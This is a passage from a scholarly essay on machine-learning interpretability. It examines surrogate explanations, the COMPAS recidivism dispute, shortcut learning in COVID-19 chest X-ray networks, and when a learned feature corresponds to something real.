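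But the model could instead multiply the square of a person's height by 30 to get a weight limit, then compare the person's weight with it. For someone 1.75 metres tall, the limit is about 92 kilograms. This version produces the same flags, since weight divided by height squared exceeds 30 exactly when weight exceeds 30 times height squared, but it never computes anyone's body mass index. The single-branch tree reproduces the flags of both versions exactly, and its one term comes from a column that the analyst added.

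### The COMPAS dispute

Linked inputs and the analyst's choice of terms both contributed to the public dispute over COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Rudin criticises. Its maker, Northpointe, bases the scores on a questionnaire with 137 variables and keeps the exact calculation secret. The news organisation ProPublica (2016) examined the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and said it had isolated the effect of race from those of criminal history, reoffending, age and gender. It did this by fitting a regression to the COMPAS scores, so the regression was a surrogate, although ProPublica did not call it one. Race had a large coefficient, and ProPublica concluded that Black defendants received higher scores than otherwise similar white defendants.

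Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, repeated the regression on a slightly modified dataset. They also found a large coefficient for race but rejected the conclusion. ProPublica had assumed that the effect of age is linear. Northpointe's documentation also suggested this, since it gives the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales, which summarise answers about past violence, education and work, and noncompliance. The formula has no term for race.

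Rudin and colleagues tested the straight line by looking at the lowest score at each age. These scores should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one, so that little except age affects them. If the published formula were exact, the lowest scores would fall on a straight line. They fell on a curve, which Rudin and colleagues approximated for the general reoffending score as

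$$s(\text{age}) = \begin{cases} -0.056 \times \text{age} - 0.179 & \text{up to about 33} \\ -0.032 \times \text{age} - 0.963 & \text{from about 33 to 50} \\ -0.021 \times \text{age} - 1.541 & \text{from about 50.} \end{cases}$$

On this estimate, the score falls by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30 but by only 0.21 between 60 and 70.

A curve that a surrogate cannot represent may appear as the effect of another variable. For example, a score might depend only on age and equal 4 at age 20, 1 at age 30 and 0 at age 40. In the data, the 20-year-olds and 40-year-olds might all belong to group A, and the 30-year-olds to group B. If an analyst fits a straight line in age with an adjustment for group, the best such surrogate starts at 4 at age 20, falls by 2 every ten years and subtracts 1 for group B. It reproduces every score in the data exactly, but it includes an effect of group that the scoring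 rule does not have. The Broward County data are much less extreme, but they also show a correlation between race and both age and criminal history.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race among the variables. Including race reduced the typical error of the best model from 0.520 to 0.506, and reduced the error of the other three kinds of model by 0.010 or less. They concluded that an accurate model's dependence on race does not prove that COMPAS depends on race, and hypothesised that COMPAS depends on it at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history.

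The first conclusion is sound. The hypothesis about race is much less certain, for the reason Rudin and colleagues give against ProPublica. An accurate model without race does not prove that COMPAS ignores race or its proxies, because the other variables can carry some of the same information. Their data also lacked all 12 questionnaire items about education and work and all 10 about substance abuse. One COMPAS question asks how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, and the answers could well be related to race. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that no one can verify their hypotheses without access to COMPAS. Their reconstruction assumes, for example, that each input contributes separately to the score.

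Jackson and Mendoza defended Northpointe in a 2020 reply to Rudin and colleagues, saying that the published formula was only an informal description and that it was an error to read it as the exact calculation. The rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, objects that the "informal description" is an equation. It asks whether the correct version transforms age, perhaps by a series of connected straight lines, before weighting it. If so, both sides could be right about the role of age. Northpointe could settle the matter by publishing the calculation, but no one could settle it by fitting another surrogate to the same scores.

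COMPAS came out of sociological research, not machine learning, so it has no learned features in the strict sense. Its subscales are the nearest equivalent, since the program computes them from the answers as intermediate quantities. Rudin and colleagues had some success with the violence score, for which they could estimate a contribution from the history of violence. For the general score, they had all four inputs to the criminal involvement subscale, but after subtracting the effect of age they found no clear relationship between those inputs and the scores. They could not tell whether the cause was bad data, missing answers or something in the calculation.

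### Fleisher's defence of idealised models

Some philosophers accept that surrogates work differently from their targets and defend them anyway. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, responds to what he calls the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a surrogate is like a respectable reason that someone invents for a decision after making it. It may sound convincing, but it is not what produced the decision, and people who accept it only think they understand. Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

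1. The surrogate does not compute the same function as the black box.
2. Its outputs sometimes differ from those of the black box.
3. A model with both of these shortcomings probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

He grants the first two premises and denies the third, because successful scientific models have the same shortcomings. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules did not interact, although they do. To explain why vampire bats share food, biologists model them as players in a repeated game. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, and neither assumption is true of bats. It still helps us understand how sharing could evolve, because it isolates the long-term benefit of returning favours.

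Fleisher argues that LIME's inaccuracies can be useful in the same ways. A weighted sum of a few terms is simple enough to follow. Greying out most of a picture indicates that those regions made no important difference to the classification. Because LIME considers only small changes to a case, it directs attention to the changes that people are most likely to make. A rejected loan applicant will probably find it more useful to learn that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision than to learn the effect of an enormous change in past borrowing.

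This is a good answer to the objection as Fleisher states it. His account of understanding requires information about causal patterns, meaning how changing one thing changes another, and the ability to use it. LIME can supply such information because it changes the inputs of $h$ and records the outputs. If a higher income does change the decision, the applicant has learned something true and useful about $h$. Critics who call every such explanation a made-up story overlook this.

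Fleisher also considers the worry that we cannot know whether a surrogate's account of a black box is true. He replies that scientific models in general face roughly the same problem, and that we should judge both by how well they fit the evidence and predict new cases. For claims about outputs, the user of a surrogate may even have an advantage over the biologist, because a user with access to $h$ can run it again with a different income, while the biologist cannot rerun the evolution of bats.

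The analogy is weaker for LIME's zeros. Physicists know when they can safely ignore interactions between molecules, partly because they have a more accurate equation to compare with the gas law. When a LIME explanation gives a word no weight, the reader cannot tell whether the word made no difference to the output or LIME had reached its limit on the number of words. Fleisher accepts that LIME sometimes sets a real influence to zero and that current methods often disagree with one another. He claims only that there is no objection in principle to using them.

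Even if we accept all of this, we still do not know which features $h$ has learned. The causal patterns Fleisher has in mind connect inputs to outputs, and those patterns are identical in the two absolute-value networks. He deliberately leaves out internal patterns because he thinks users do not want to know about the activity of individual units or about higher-level features that people cannot comprehend. He may be right about loan applicants. The argument from the absolute-value networks also does not depend on the premise he rejects. If a surrogate computed exactly the same function as its black box, his first two premises would be false, but we would be just as uncertain about the hidden quantities.

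Fleisher treats the relation between a network and the world as a separate question. He says that even if we learned which features of the world a network tracks, the network would remain partly opaque, because those features would probably be too complex for us to understand. He does not suggest that LIME could identify them.

### Toy surrogate models

Páez also compares surrogates with scientific models, but he thinks the usual accounts of idealisation do not fit surrogates. He defends very simple surrogates, such as short rule lists and small decision trees, which he calls toy surrogate models. Some scientific idealisations are temporary, and scientists remove them as their mathematics and computers improve. A toy surrogate's simplifications are not temporary in this way, because adding back all the missing detail would turn the surrogate into the model it was meant to explain.

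Other idealisations keep only the factors that make a difference. Páez denies that toy surrogates do this either, because there are usually many equally accurate surrogates, which can use different variables and weights. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect. He also says that a surrogate and its target can be different types of algorithm, and that there is "no guarantee that they are using exactly the same features".

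Páez concludes that the value of a toy surrogate lies in what people can do with it. On his account, someone understands a model if they can use it successfully and correctly work out what it would do in other circumstances. A good surrogate improves these abilities, and Páez insists that developers test with users whether theirs do. He complains that they seldom run such tests, citing a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating one popular kind of explanation included a user study.

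This is a reasonable standard for a tool, and a surrogate can meet it without resembling the inside of $h$. Someone who knows the rule "if $x$ is negative, change its sign" can predict every output of both absolute-value networks. By Páez's standard, that person understands both networks well. Knowing which network had a hidden unit for negative numbers would not improve their predictions.

Páez requires users to be able to match the model's inputs, its outputs and the relation between them to things they recognise in the world, which he says they do using "folk or expert theories". The connection between the model and the world therefore comes from what users already believe or know about the subject. This helps when their theories are right, but the surrogate does not test those theories and can seem to confirm a mistaken one.

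Páez's main example is the decision tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes model. He suggests that patients could use it to see which changes in their habits, such as lowering their cholesterol and smoking less, would move them into the low-risk group. He acknowledges that a surrogate does not provide the causal knowledge needed for such advice, and describes its correlations as a starting point for further research. In the same tree, a fungal nail infection can place an older patient in the low-risk group. A patient who understood the tree in Páez's sense could correctly predict how the infection affects the classification and still be wrong about what protects people from diabetes.

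## Why an accurate model and a faithful explanation do not add up to a claim about the world

Suppose a surrogate agrees with the black box $h$ on every input, and someone has examined the inside of $h$ and confirmed that it computes the features the surrogate names. Suppose too that $h$ predicts real outcomes very well. We still could not conclude that those features correspond to real things, because people can completely understand an accurate model and still lack evidence that it works the way the world does.

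### Schelling's checkerboard

Sullivan calls this lack of evidence link uncertainty and introduces it with a model that is not a black box. Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether individual preferences could racially segregate neighbourhoods without institutional racism. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and left some squares empty. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours were of the other kind, he moved it to the closest empty square, and he repeated this until no coin had to move. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule let a coin stay where most of its neighbours were of the other kind.

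Philosophers call this a how-possibly explanation, because it identifies something that could cause segregation. A how-actually explanation would identify what did cause it in real cities, which requires evidence that people move for such reasons. According to Sullivan, the first empirical tests came many years later, in 1991 and 1992, and gave limited evidence that preferences are one actual cause. If the tests had shown that institutional racism caused all segregation, the checkerboard would have worked the same way but would not have explained any real city. Opacity was not the obstacle to explaining real cities, since anyone can learn Schelling's rule in a minute.

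Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. The first identifies melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Its link uncertainty is low because doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer.

The second, called "deep patient", predicts new diagnoses from medical records. Its developers trained it on data from about 700,000 patients and tested its predictions for 78 conditions, including schizophrenia. It was more accurate than competing models but had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. The developers suspected that doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that the frequency of testing no longer distinguishes the patients who have it. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, not just the development of disease.

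The third network predicts from photographs on dating websites whether a person is gay or straight. Given five photographs of each person, it scored 91% for men and 83% for women on a measure of how well it told the two groups apart. Its developers took this as support for a theory that prenatal hormones influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they also noted that the network responded to grooming and to the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with prenatal hormones. The network's accuracy, even if real, is therefore poor evidence for the theory.

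Sullivan's comparison makes a good case that opacity is not the only obstacle to understanding the world through a model. In the melanoma example, medical knowledge about moles makes it likely that the photographs contain the right information, but a particular network could still respond to something else in them, such as the lighting. Sullivan allows for this by requiring some high-level knowledge of what a model responds to. Establishing correspondence therefore requires evidence about both the subject and the network.

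### Explaining the model or explaining the patient

People who ask why a model made a prediction may want to know about the model or about the world, and they often don't say which. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines a patient called Jack. A highly accurate model diagnoses Jack with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms and does not fit the usual profile. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor want an explanation.

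One possible answer is that the model would have given a different diagnosis if Jack's recorded heart rate had been lower. This is a causal claim about the model, which anyone with access to the model can check by rerunning it with a lower heart rate. But Jack may want to know what is happening in his body, and the same answer could be badly misleading about that. His heart rate may only be a proxy for some unmeasured biological mechanism that causes the disease. A record with a lower heart rate and everything else unchanged may also describe a body that could not exist.

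Watson uses this distinction to settle a dispute about measuring the importance of input variables. Marginal measures, which he says include the usual forms of LIME and SHAP, change one variable without regard to the others. Conditional measures assess what a variable adds once the others are known. At the hospital that records each temperature with two devices that always agree, a model might use only the first reading. A marginal measure then gives all the importance to the first reading, which is correct about the model. A conditional measure gives both readings zero importance, which is also correct, because neither adds information about the patient once the other is known.

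Watson concludes that marginal measures suit people auditing a model and that conditional measures suit people who want to learn about the system it describes. The first claim seems right. The second holds only if, as he specifies, researchers also build a causal model of the system, because conditional importance alone doesn't distinguish causes from effects. A fever may help predict an infection even given everything else in the record, but the fever didn't cause the infection.

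A well-known case from pneumonia care shows how a pattern can be true of the data and still mislead. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. Patients with asthma had a low risk of death in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sullivan (2022) explains in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem* that the project assumed a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. That assumption could be dangerously false for patients with asthma, even if the network predicted their risk in hospital accurately.

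The researchers noticed the asthma pattern in a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data as the network, and inferred that the network had probably learned it too. To Sullivan's knowledge, nobody applied an explanation method to the network itself. The inference was a sensible reason not to use the network, but it did not establish what the network had learned.

### Medical costs and house prices

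A surrogate can have high fidelity to its black box and still predict the world much less accurately than the black box does. In *Faithful to What?*, Jackson Eshbaugh trained neural networks on three datasets and fitted a linear surrogate to each network. He also fitted an ordinary linear model directly to the data as a baseline. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R squared of 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R squared of 0.87, the baseline 0.78 and the surrogate only 0.67. For someone who wanted a simple formula for medical costs, the linear model fitted directly to the data was therefore a better choice than the surrogate.

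It is tempting to conclude that the surrogate missed the curved or interacting patterns that made the network accurate. It did miss them, but so did the baseline, which is also linear, so this can't explain why the surrogate did worse than the baseline. To see what could, let $y$ be a person's actual cost and let $f(x)$ be the true average cost for people with inputs $x$. For any linear model $g$, with averages taken over an unlimited population,

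$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - g(x))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y - f(x))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x) - g(x))^2\bigr].$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $g$, so the line that best fits the costs is also the line that best fits $f$. If the network had learned $f$ exactly, the surrogate and the baseline would therefore be the same line. The surrogate's shortfall must come from the network's errors or from how Eshbaugh fitted and scored the models on limited data.

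The reported scores suggest that fitting and scoring played a large part. Write $b$ for the baseline. If all the scores came from the same unlimited population, and both lines were the best possible, the difference $b - g$ would be the best linear correction to the network's errors. Adding it to the network's output would raise the network's R squared by exactly the gap between the two lines:

$$0.87 + (0.78 - 0.67) = 0.98.$$

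So a simple weighted sum of the inputs would correct almost all of the network's errors. This is possible, but training usually removes errors that simple. Small samples or an imperfect fit more likely account for much of the gap.

Eshbaugh's second real dataset covered California house prices. He trained the network only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then also tested it on the lowest and highest 10%. The errors below are root-mean-square errors against the actual prices.

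| Homes | Surrogate's fidelity (R squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate's fidelity to the network was a poor guide to how accurately it predicted prices. Fidelity was the same for middle and highest incomes, but the surrogate was clearly less accurate than the network at middle incomes and apparently more accurate at the highest, which were outside the range of the network's training data. The result for the highest incomes is not very secure, since the surrogate's advantage of 0.086 is only slightly larger than the reported spread of 0.069 in the network's error. At the lowest incomes, fidelity fell by more than half, yet the surrogate predicted prices slightly better than it did at middle incomes.

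This small study, by one author, tested only linear surrogates. Its abstract mentions "several cases" in which surrogates did worse than linear baselines, but the paper reports only one, the medical costs. On the third dataset, an artificial curve, the surrogate and the baseline both scored about −0.01, and there is no baseline for the house prices. One clear example is enough to refute the idea that high fidelity guarantees accuracy about the world, but the study cannot show how often fidelity and accuracy differ or by how much.

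There is also a limit to how far they can come apart. Measured on the same cases,

$$\text{RMSE}(g, y) \le \text{RMSE}(g, h) + \text{RMSE}(h, y).$$

If a surrogate's predictions are very close to the network's, and the network's are very close to the actual outcomes, then the surrogate's predictions must also be close to the outcomes. But there is no similar guarantee for causes or mechanisms, so a surrogate can accurately predict someone's medical costs without identifying what causes them.

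### Oh and Jin's argument

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that better models and better explanations cannot by themselves close this gap. Their argument covers every kind of explanation derived from a trained model, including detailed accounts of its internal circuits, so $g$ now stands for any such explanation, not just a surrogate.

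Scientists who explain an accurate model usually assess its reliability by comparing its predictions $h(x)$ with the outcomes $y$, which gives us a reason to believe the predictions. They also assess the explanation's faithfulness by comparing the explanation $g$ with the model $h$, which shows what the model computes. But they want a claim about the structure of the phenomenon, by which Oh and Jin mean its "causal, mechanistic, or counterfactual organisation". Neither comparison involves the process that leads from $x$ to $y$ in the world. Making both stricter would therefore make us more certain about the outcomes and the model, but would not show whether the model reaches the outcomes by the same process.

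Some philosophers hold that a model's good record of tracking the world is enough to justify belief in its results. Oh and Jin agree for predictions. A doctor can reasonably trust a diagnosis from a thoroughly tested model without knowing how the model reached it. Oh and Jin object only when someone uses the same record to support a claim about mechanism.

They also think that how-possibly explanations need some outside support. A faithful description of a model includes features that bear on the phenomenon and features that are useful only because of how the data was collected, without distinguishing between them. Before a feature can count as a serious hypothesis, someone has to relate it to existing theory, evidence from better-understood systems or a possible test. This is stricter than Sullivan's view of the deep patient model, but the two positions are compatible, because Sullivan's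 main how-possibly claim is that a single model can predict many diseases from past records, and the model's accuracy supports that.

Oh and Jin add that scientists already recognise the gap in practice, since they would not announce a mechanism on the basis of a faithful explanation alone. That is surely true of many scientists, but the habit of checking is less universal than Oh and Jin suggest. Wanyonyi and colleagues used the first branch of a surrogate tree to suggest what most influences heart risk, with even less support than a faithful explanation would give.

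Oh and Jin develop the argument through three cases, in which the model agrees with the world more and more widely.

### A proxy that fails at new hospitals

Their first case comes from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way as several published systems for detecting COVID-19. The study's first dataset combined 112,120 negative images from one US hospital with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites. Any difference between the two sources could therefore help a network guess the diagnosis.

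DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They report an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, which they had expected to be safer because the positive and negative images came from the same region. Those networks scored 0.995 on images from their own sources and 0.70 on the first dataset.

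The researchers looked for less troubling explanations for the performance gap. Simpler models lost just as much performance. Some of the Spanish patients might have had COVID-19 without visible signs in their lungs, but the gap remained when the researchers counted as positive only images in which a radiologist had noted such signs.

They also made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart or the laterality marker, a label on the X-ray that distinguishes left from right. The style of this marker differed between the positive and negative sources.

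To check that the networks relied on the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about even, and lowered them for the positive image from about 22,000 to 1 in favour to about 79 to 1 in favour. For comparison, the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's score by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score by more.

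The network still classified the positive image as positive after the swap, so it did not rely on the markers alone. Some evidence also suggested that networks can learn real signs of the disease from these images. When the researchers trained a separate kind of network to make negative images look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, but it also altered the markers and the borders.

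This complicates the lesson of Sullivan's melanoma example. Doctors already knew that COVID-19 can change how the lungs look on an X-ray, so the link between the images and the disease was well supported. The networks still got much of their accuracy from something else.

Oh and Jin point out that the saliency maps did not distinguish signs of disease from accidents of data collection. The maps correctly showed that the networks relied on the lungs and on the markers, but they presented both in the same way. The researchers had to know what radiologists look for and where the images came from to tell which was which.

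### A proxy that holds wherever anyone can test

Testing a model at a second hospital can reveal that it relies on a marker specific to the first, but not that it relies on a proxy present at both. DeGrave and colleagues noticed that the shoulders tended to appear higher in the positive images than in the negative ones. When they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose more than 600-fold. The same difference in positioning was present in the Spanish data, so a network could use it and still do well there. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of disease. That is plausible, but their evidence that positioning carries over was a comparison of average images from each source, which does not show how much of the remaining accuracy it explains.

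Oh and Jin consider the extreme case, in which sick patients are always in one position and healthy patients in another, in every group that anyone can test. If one model responds to the disease and another to the position, they make the same predictions for every available patient, so any score calculated from those predictions is the same for both. Testing at another hospital would help only if some patients there broke this pattern, and by assumption none do. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that, in practice, more data does not necessarily prevent models from learning such shortcuts.

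A sick patient imaged in the position used for healthy patients would show whether the model responds to disease or to position. Since the data include no such patient, researchers have to edit an image to add signs of disease without changing the position, or find a ward that images everyone in the same position. Both methods require knowledge about the disease or the ward that researchers cannot get from the model.

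Oh and Jin's argument about test records is sound, but it is about reliability. Faithfulness can still help a great deal in this case. Faithful explanations would show that one model uses the lungs and the other uses the shoulders, and any radiologist would know which to worry about. This works because positioning is a familiar problem. If the explanation showed an unfamiliar texture in the lungs instead, the radiologist might not know whether it was a new sign of disease or a side effect of the scanner. Faithful explanations are therefore better at exposing proxies that experts already know about than at confirming discoveries.

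A surrogate fitted only to real patients does not offer even this much protection, because it would be the same for both models.

### A perfect predictor with the wrong structure

In Oh and Jin's last case, there is no misleading proxy and the model is right about every possible input. They argue that the model's structure can still differ from the phenomenon's, just as the two absolute-value networks differed in structure.

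A staircase light with a switch at each end makes a simple example. Two wires, A and B, run between the switches. Each switch connects to wire A when it is up and to wire B when it is down, and the light is on when both switches connect to the same wire. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the positions of the switches, with 1 for up and 0 for down. Two models that predict the light perfectly are

$$h_1 = x_1 x_2 + (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = 1 - (x_1 - x_2)^2.$$

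In the first model, $x_1 x_2$ equals 1 exactly when current flows through wire A, and the other product does the same for wire B. The second model subtracts one position from the other and squares the result. A faithful explanation of the second model would report the subtraction, but no part of the wiring performs a subtraction.

The difference matters if someone cuts wire A. The light then comes on only when both switches are down. We can predict this from the first model by deleting $x_1 x_2$, but the second model has no part that stands for wire A. Someone who knew only that a model predicted the light perfectly, and had a faithful description of that model, could not tell whether the parts in the description corresponded to parts of the wiring. If this person believed that they did, and happened to have the first model, Oh and Jin would say that the belief was true by luck and was not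 knowledge.

Oh and Jin say that agreement in behaviour "fixes nothing about agreement in structure", and they count counterfactual relations as part of structure. This is too strong if the agreement covers what happens when people intervene. If we have flipped each switch ourselves in every combination, either model correctly predicts that flipping one switch will change the light. That is a counterfactual fact about the staircase, although we cannot learn how it is wired from either test record. Data gathered only by watching would not support the same conclusion without further assumptions. For example, we could not learn from the pneumonia data alone what would happen to patients with asthma if hospitals sent them home. So even this limited knowledge of structure depends on knowing how people collected the data, as Oh and Jin would point out.

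The second qualification concerns evidence that falls short of proof. Oh and Jin argue that credentials which a false belief could equally have do not justify a true one. Taken generally, this would rule out a lot of ordinary evidence, since a positive medical test can also be wrong. Reliability can make a match in structure more probable by eliminating models that predict badly. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the models that training might produce has the right structure, that all of these predict well, and that 1 in 10 of the others do too. Learning that our model predicts well raises the probability that it has the right structure from 1% to about 9%:

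$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 0.09.$$

Nine per cent is far too low to establish the claim. More testing could raise the figure, but only until the remaining wrong models are ones that pass every test. The proportions in this example are also invented. To estimate real ones, we would have to know how often training on a problem of this kind produces a model that works like the phenomenon, and we cannot learn that from the model's accuracy or from a faithful explanation. Oh and Jin's conclusion holds if it means that the two assessments do not settle the matter without outside information, though reliability is still some evidence.

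### Building causal knowledge into the model

A natural objection is that researchers can constrain a model in advance to share the phenomenon's structure, as some do by building known physical relations into a network. A faithful explanation of such a model would also describe the phenomenon.

Oh and Jin accept that it might. They reply that the researchers supplied the structure by choosing the restriction, so reliability and faithfulness did not reveal it. The restriction also applies only down to a certain level of detail. It may fix which parts the model has and how they feed into each other, but leave open how the model carries out each step.

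The X-ray networks help show what this reply gets right. Suppose the researchers had erased everything outside the lungs before training. The networks could not have used markers or shoulders, and a faithful explanation would have shown that the predictions depended on the lungs. But nobody would have discovered from this that COVID-19 affects the lungs, because the researchers would have erased the rest for that very reason. Networks restricted to the lungs could also still use differences between image sources, such as sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found that sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, although not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

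Researchers can still learn about the world from a restricted model, and the reply goes too far if it implies otherwise. Someone who assumes that the force of a spring is proportional to how far it stretches can still use data to measure how stiff the spring is. The data can also count against the assumption, because a model built on the wrong relation may predict badly however long it trains. If researchers build two rival theories into two models and only one predicts well, they have learned something about the phenomenon, provided that they trained both models properly and that the other theory is not also compatible with the data.

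The point about levels of detail is true, but it doesn't rule out claims about mechanisms, which usually stop at some level. A doctor can know that a blocked artery caused a heart attack without knowing how every molecule in the artery behaved. Similarly, a model that shares the main parts of a mechanism could support a claim about those parts even if it computes each step differently from nature. It is harder to show that a component does what its label indicates. Researchers may label one part of a network "lung opacity" and route every prediction through it, but if sharp images from one source also raise its value, the network's predictions can still depend on the image's source under the label of opacity.

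## What it takes for a learned feature to correspond to something real

Labelling a feature does not settle what it stands for. For a learned feature to correspond to a real entity, four conditions have to hold:

1. Information: people can read from the network's activity whether the entity is present, or how much of it there is.
2. Use: the network relies on that information to produce its output.
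3. Tracking: the feature follows the entity even without the things that usually accompany it, and does not respond to those things alone.
4. Reality: the entity exists in the part of the world that the claim is about, and is not an artefact of how people produced the data.

Evidence for one condition is easy to mistake for evidence for all four, but each can hold without the next.

### Information that a network does not use

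Take a network with two hidden units that simply copy its two inputs:

$$z_1 = x_1, \qquad z_2 = x_2, \qquad h = z_1 + 0 \cdot z_2.$$

One can read $x_2$ exactly from $z_2$, but changing $z_2$ does not change the output. Trained networks seldom have weights of exactly zero, but something similar can happen on a larger scale. The early layers of an image classifier may still carry much of the original picture, including details irrelevant to the classification. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, points out that deeper layers lose information. A detail that someone can read from an early layer may therefore never reach the output.

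*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) discusses a case from materials science in which researchers may have been too quick to treat information as knowledge. Their network predicts a material's formation enthalpy, the heat released or absorbed when it forms from its elements. They examined the activity in its layers and found that the first layer grouped elements by their position in the periodic table, while later layers seemed to reflect interactions between elements. They concluded that such networks can learn "essential domain knowledge".

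Duede objects that they assumed, without establishing, that the layers represent such things. The groupings deserve some weight, since elements in the same column of the periodic table behave alike and a network that predicts chemistry could well benefit from treating them alike. But a pattern in the network's activity is evidence only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, someone would have to disturb the grouping and check whether the predictions got worse.

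*Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes in detail a test of this kind that Bau and colleagues ran in 2018 on a network that generates images. They first looked for hidden units whose activity matched where trees appeared in the generated images, then set those units to zero. The more units they switched off, the fewer trees the network produced. This is good evidence that the network used the units to make trees, and matching alone could not have provided it.

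### An aeroplane detector that detects sky

A network can use a feature heavily without the feature tracking what people think it tracks. Suppose 1,000 photographs divide as follows.

| | Sky visible | No sky visible |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 450 | 50 |
| No aeroplane | 50 | 450 |

A network classifies 1,000 photographs by whether they show an aeroplane, using a single hidden unit that responds only to sky. It correctly classifies the 450 aeroplanes with sky and the 450 other pictures without sky, so its accuracy is 90%, but it misses all 50 aeroplanes without sky.

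This unit passes the tests for information and use. From its activity, we can predict correctly nine times out of ten whether a picture contains an aeroplane. If we switch it off, the network outputs "no aeroplane" every time and its accuracy falls to 50%. A surrogate with the rule "output 'aeroplane' when there is an aeroplane" would match the network's output on 900 of the 1,000 pictures, a fidelity of 90%.

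A unit that does respond to aeroplanes, but makes a mistake on one picture in ten at random, gets the same overall scores as the sky unit. It also finds 450 aeroplanes, misses 50 and raises 50 false alarms. We can tell the two units apart only by scoring the unusual pictures separately. Of the 50 aeroplanes without sky, the aeroplane unit finds about 45 and the sky unit finds none. Of the 50 pictures with sky but no aeroplane, the aeroplane unit raises a false alarm on about 5 and the sky unit on all 50.

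Higher accuracy would not show that the sky unit detects aeroplanes. If 495 of the aeroplanes had sky behind them and only 5 of the other pictures did, the unit would be 99% accurate and would still miss every aeroplane without sky. The score would be higher because the photographs were more uniform, which would also leave fewer unusual pictures to reveal the problem.

Duede mentions the real problem that wildlife photographs tend to have blurry backgrounds, so a network may identify an eagle from the blur. The X-ray networks that responded to laterality markers and shoulders had a similar problem.

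Removing information from the data can leave the same doubt. In a study that Boge discusses, Chang and colleagues (2018) simulated collisions involving a hypothetical particle, Z′. They weighted the simulated events so that every value of the particle's reconstructed mass was equally common, which removed the peak that normally reveals a particle. In one version of the simulation, their network then did no better than guessing. In another, where the particle interacted with matter and antimatter at different strengths, they also had to remove information about the angles at which electrons and positrons scattered.

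The network's success depended on something the weighting removed. But as Boge points out, flattening the mass distribution also changes the distributions of other quantities. The result therefore supports the claim that the network used the mass or something closely tied to it, and deciding between them would take further tests.

### Features of things that do not exist

Even if further tests showed that the network in the collision study tracks the mass of Z′ whatever else varies, its feature would be tracking a particle that physicists put into a simulation. No experiment on the network could show whether that particle exists in nature. Boge notes that simulations have to assume a mass for an undiscovered particle, and a network that learns to rely on that value may miss a real particle with a different mass.

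Records of real people can also contain entities that don't exist. Suppose a hospital's software enters an age of 99 whenever a patient's age is unknown. These patients might have other things in common, perhaps because many arrived unconscious, and a network could learn a feature for "99-year-olds". The feature might follow the age entry perfectly even when researchers varied every other reading. It would still correspond to a real gap in the records, not to the very old patients its name suggests.

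Whether a feature meets the reality condition therefore depends on what someone claims it corresponds to. A laterality marker is a real object, so a feature that tracks it corresponds to something in the radiology department, but it would be wrong to say that the feature corresponds to something in the patient's lungs.

### Naming a feature from example images

To find out what a unit stands for, people often look at the images that activate it most. In the aeroplane example, nine out of ten pictures with sky also contain an aeroplane, so "aeroplane" would be a natural name for the sky unit.

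Network dissection, a method that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, is more careful because it compares regions within images. It marks the region $A$ where a unit's activity is exceptionally high and the region $C$ that carries a given label, such as "sky" or "airplane". It then scores the match by the overlap between them, added up over all the images:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{area in both } A \text{ and } C}{\text{area in } A \text{ or } C \text{ or both}}.$$

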